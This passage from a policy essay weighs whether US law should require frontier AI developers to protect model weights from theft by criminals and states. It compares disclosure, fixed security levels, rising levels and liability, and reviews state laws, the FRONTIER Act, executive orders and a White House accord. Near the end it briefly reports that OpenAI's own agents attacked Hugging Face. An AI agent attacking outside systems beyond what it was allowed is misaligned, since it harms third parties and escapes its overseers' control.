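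Some harm from a stolen model would also last longer than the thief's advantage. US officials worry that the most powerful models could solve the mathematical problems that protect encrypted data, though they described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. ProtoThema reports that foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. A state that stole a model with this ability could read old messages from banks and governments that had never dealt with the developer.

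The premise is therefore convincing only for a model that is much better than freely available ones at something dangerous.

### Whether companies spend too little

Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that AI labs are recruiting from US intelligence agencies, apparently including the CIA. Anthropic says it has invested significantly in securing its weights. These efforts show that the companies take the threat seriously, but they may still spend less than the public's potential losses would justify.

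In the example, the company would buy the extra security voluntarily if a theft would cost it more than $16.7 billion. A large developer might well lose that much if a competitor openly sold a copy of its best model. It would lose much less if a foreign intelligence service used the weights in secret, because the spies would not take its customers. The company may therefore lose least from the kind of theft that endangers the public most, which is the best reason to expect developers to underinvest in security.

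Competition makes the problem worse because a company that isolates its systems will probably develop models more slowly than rivals that do not. A rule for every American developer would remove that disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against foreign ones.

Anne Neuberger, who has run intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA) and served as a US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more and "should frankly be required to", according to the Free Press Journal (2026). The reported rating of OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 supports her claim that they could do more. Whether the law should require more also depends on whether officials would require the right things.

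### What regulators know

The $1 billion of security is worth buying only if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 1.9 percentage points. If a regulator chose measures that cut the chance from 10% to 9%, society would spend $1 billion for an expected benefit of $0.52 billion.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a real company, because there are no confirmed thefts to count. A regulator would have to rely on expert judgement, as RAND did. RAND's experts agreed much more about the levels up to SL3 than about SL4 and SL5. Officials therefore have reasonable grounds for specifying measures against criminals and insiders, but much weaker grounds for specifying them against states. This is a problem for the argument, because theft by states is the threat against which companies have the least reason to spend enough on their own.

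### Four ways to write the duty

| Design | What the company must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Describe your practices | Publish its security measures and follow them | It can promise very little |
| Fixed level, such as SL3 | Be able to stop a named class of attacker | The level is too high for some models and too low for others |
| Level that rises with capability | Add protection as its models become more dangerous | It gains by finding its models less dangerous |
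| Liability after a breach | Pay for the harm that a theft causes | Victims may never prove where the harm came from |

The US states use the first design. Under that design, the company in the invented example would describe its existing security accurately and keep its $1 billion. The law would not require it to do more, though bad publicity might persuade it to.

A fixed security level forces developers to spend money on security, but it treats all covered models alike. If the law required SL3, a developer whose model was no better than a free one would pay for protection that helped almost nobody. Another developer, whose model could break encryption, would comply at SL3 and still be unable to stop a capable intelligence service from stealing the weights.

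Raising the required level of security over time avoids this. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested first requiring developers to tell the government about their protections, then requiring stricter protections as models improve, citing RAND's levels as an example. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something similar, based on the US government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, list the safeguards each level requires, and publish the scale within six months. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

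The comparison with biosafety does not hold for timing. A biologist usually knows which pathogen is in a sample before choosing a laboratory, but a developer learns what a model can do during or after training, when the weights already exist. If the security duty began only after testing, a dangerous model could spend weeks under security meant for a weaker one. The law could instead require developers to forecast a model's abilities and protect it accordingly from the start of training.

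A required security level that rises with a model's capabilities also gives the developer in the example a $1 billion incentive to score low on capability tests. Independent testing and good model cards would help, because outsiders could then challenge a claim that a model belongs on a lower level.

Liability would make the company pay the public's losses. If it expected to bear the full $52 billion, it would spend the $1 billion without any official telling it how. But if victims recover only 20% of their losses on average, the company saves 0.06 × (2 + 0.2 × 50), or $0.72 billion, and again declines to spend the $1 billion. Victims would have to recover about 29% for the company's savings to cover the cost of the security.

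That would be difficult after a secret theft by a state. Victims might not know that the attacker used AI, let alone whose model it was, and a company that lost the lawsuit might not have $50 billion. Liability is more promising against criminals whom the police catch with a copy of the weights.

Of the four, the rising level is the hardest to administer, but it best fits the argument from harm, because the value of preventing a theft depends on what the thief could do with the model.

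### Checklists, delay and small companies

Critics of compulsory standards fear that security staff will work to satisfy auditors instead of stopping attackers. The non-profit Fathom (2026), which promotes independent checks on AI, argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". It favours a single standard for outcomes and would license competing organisations to verify that companies meet it. They could keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke their licences if their work failed.

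This answers the objection about outdated lists, but thefts may be too rare to expose a bad verifier. Suppose a careless verifier approves ten companies that each have a 10% chance of a theft in a year, and a careful one approves ten that each have a 4% chance. The chance of a year with no thefts is 35% for the careless verifier's companies and 66% for the careful one's. One year without thefts would therefore be weak evidence of which verifier was careless, even if every theft were discovered. The government would also need to attack the approved systems itself, or hire people to do so.

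A second objection is that security slows research. This can be serious, since a delay also postpones whatever good the model would do. In the example, the security would still be worthwhile if delay cost society up to $2.12 billion on top of the $1 billion. Some people worry that delay would lose a lead over China, but a theft could also give China that lead.

Large companies can also afford security more easily than small ones. A start-up worth $2 billion could not spend $1 billion on protecting its weights. Exempting the start-up would help it but leave the public exposed if its model were stolen. It may be better to let small developers rent space in facilities that already meet the standard. A capability threshold that rises as free models improve would also spare the many small companies whose models are less capable than the free ones.

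The last objection is that no developer can yet stop the most capable states from stealing model weights, as Anthropic has acknowledged. A law that required such protection immediately would in effect ban the models it covered. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature that did not want one could require a plan first and compliance by a later date. The law could use the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029, though that is ambitious. A legal deadline would also give chip makers a reason to build the hardware that SL5 needs.

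### What the government knows about attackers

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, argued for more government involvement. She said the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's specialised expertise, the Free Press Journal reports. Her reasoning is sound, because a company cannot design defences against methods it does not know about.

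Belfield also thought companies might need help from intelligence and security agencies at SL4 and SL5. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an "AI threat fusion center". Fusion centers are offices where agencies pool what they know about threats.

Neuberger thinks the companies could already do much more, while Rosen emphasises what they would gain from government help, and both can be right. A company can screen its staff more often or let fewer of them copy the weights without secret intelligence, but it may need some to recognise a chip that a foreign spy agency has altered. The government could also help without compulsion, by briefing companies that volunteer.

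When security measures rest on classified advice, outsiders cannot check the evidence for them. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the national security risks are real but warns that blind trust in the state could leave frontier AI with the intelligence community or "capricious political appointees". One way to limit this danger would be to let the intelligence agencies advise on threats while a civilian regulator, answerable to the courts, sets and enforces the standard.

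### State law or one national rule

A state can require a model card without secret information, but to write a security standard that would stop foreign spies, it would need knowledge that the federal government mostly holds. The case for federal control is therefore much stronger for weight security than for model cards.

The best argument for state law is that the states have acted and Congress has not. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate on 1 December in which Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy. His bill, which he withdrew this year and plans to reintroduce, would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. But Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and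 a stolen model is a clear example.

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued for a consistent national standard. He cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do so.

Conflicts between state requirements are a better argument for a single rule than differences in strictness. A company subject to SL3 in one state and SL4 in another could satisfy both by meeting SL4, the stricter standard. But if one state required constant monitoring of staff who handle weights and another state's privacy law forbade it, the company could not satisfy both with the same staff.

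CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and it depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it provides almost no evidence about security rules for a few frontier developers.

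Congress could override, or "pre-empt", state laws completely, or it could set a floor and let states go further. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the third speaker in the debate, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. With a floor, someone has to decide which law is stronger, and that can be difficult. For example, a state rule requiring SL2 from thirty companies would be less strict than a federal rule requiring SL3 from ten, but it would protect more weights.

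### Federal measures as of December 2026

No federal statute yet requires frontier developers to publish model cards or meet a security standard. The main proposals and executive actions differ in which of the two duties they address.

| Measure | Status | Model cards | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Draft from June 2026, since split into several bills | Yes | Yes, including a government audit |
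| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; one sponsor is rewriting it | Yes | Yes, with minimum requirements to follow |
| Executive Order 14365 | Signed December 2025 | No; attacks state AI laws | No; attacks state AI laws |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2026; its framework is secret | No public report | No published standard |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Not directly | Not directly |
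| OpenAI's proposals | Published by the company | Yes | Yes, but no level named |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. They divided it because a single bill could have gone to eight committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven of the resulting bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

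The draft would have required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine the measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such an audit would give legislators evidence but would not itself make the weights safer. The draft would also have suspended for three years state laws on how developers build models. Trahan's office said this would cover AB 2013, the Californian law on training data that xAI is fighting in court, so Congress could end that dispute before the judges do. Fiefia objected to a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

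### The FRONTIER Act

The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), lists model cards among the bill's requirements. The bill also covers the security of model weights and would close several gaps in the state laws.

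As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would:

- count any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, and require a report within 72 hours;
- give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an unredacted copy of every document that a developer redacts;
- require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year;
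- fine developers up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

A company that discovered a theft on 1 March would have to report it by 4 March, even if the thieves had not yet used the model. Ignoring a promised two-person rule for six months could cost a company about $180 million, compared with possibly $1 million in California.

The bill is less clear about how secure the weights must be. Large developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they protect "nonpublic model weights", and then comply with those frameworks. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set "minimum requirements" for the frameworks, including the part on security, and would review them every year. "Minimum requirements" could mean only that each framework must cover certain topics in enough detail, which would be a disclosure duty. It could also mean that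 the protections must reach a certain strength, which would be a conduct duty and would let the Under Secretary require something like SL3 without another vote in Congress. Which duty applies would depend largely on how officials and courts interpret the phrase.

For the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed verifier would also report at least every six months on whether the company's measures keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The bill treats the risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, which is a poor test for security spending. If the model in the invented example brought $20 billion in benefits, it could pass despite $5 billion of expected harm to the public from theft, even though another $1 billion of security would prevent $3 billion of that harm. A better test would be whether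 the next security measure is worth its cost.

The bill also leaves a gap for start-ups. Only "large" developers would have to secure their weights, which the bill defines as those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million in revenue. The imaginary Heron Labs, with no revenue, would escape this duty however much it spent. Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report, but it would need to include only the risk assessments it conducted under its framework. Heron Labs would not need a framework, so its report could omit risk assessments.

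The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Weight security is not among them, so a state that required SL3 could argue that the bill would not block its law. A developer would probably reply that the federal rules on frameworks already cover the subject.

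The bill's future depends on the new Congress. Obernolte said in November that Republicans hoped to pass it before 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

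### Executive orders, the accord and OpenAI's proposals

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Executive Order 14365, signed that December, directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation already overrides some conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's argument that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. None of these actions would replace a state's rules on model cards or the security of model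 weights with federal ones.

Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before release. It also directs the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests to determine which models qualify. Participation is voluntary because an executive order cannot create new duties for companies unless a statute already authorizes it. The White House showed a draft of the framework to the laboratories in July, then decided to keep it secret.

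De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that developers cannot predict which models the government will review and cannot challenge a decision they don't understand. She also notes that the administration reportedly told the federal centre that evaluates AI models to stop publishing its assessments. Officials may then learn a great deal about a model's dangers without telling the public, so this arrangement is no substitute for a model card. It also sets no public standard for guarding weights.

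De Mooy suggests following the example of export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules and kept its assessment methods classified. For weight security, a regulator could likewise publish the security level each kind of model requires and brief companies privately on the attackers they face.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor could examine how a company tests its models or guards its weights, but the reported terms set no minimum standard for either. The accord is voluntary, so a company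 that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

Earlier in September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. It had already endorsed the Illinois law, which it described as one of the strongest in the country, according to Mondaq. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes harmonised rules on transparency and argues that governments should require frontier developers to "secure the systems they control". It bases this partly on an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. A company's request for a law that would bind it is some evidence that voluntary effort has not been enough. But the request may commit OpenAI to little, because the passage does not specify which attackers a developer should have to stop. A duty to stop criminals would be far cheaper to meet than a duty to stop a foreign intelligence service.
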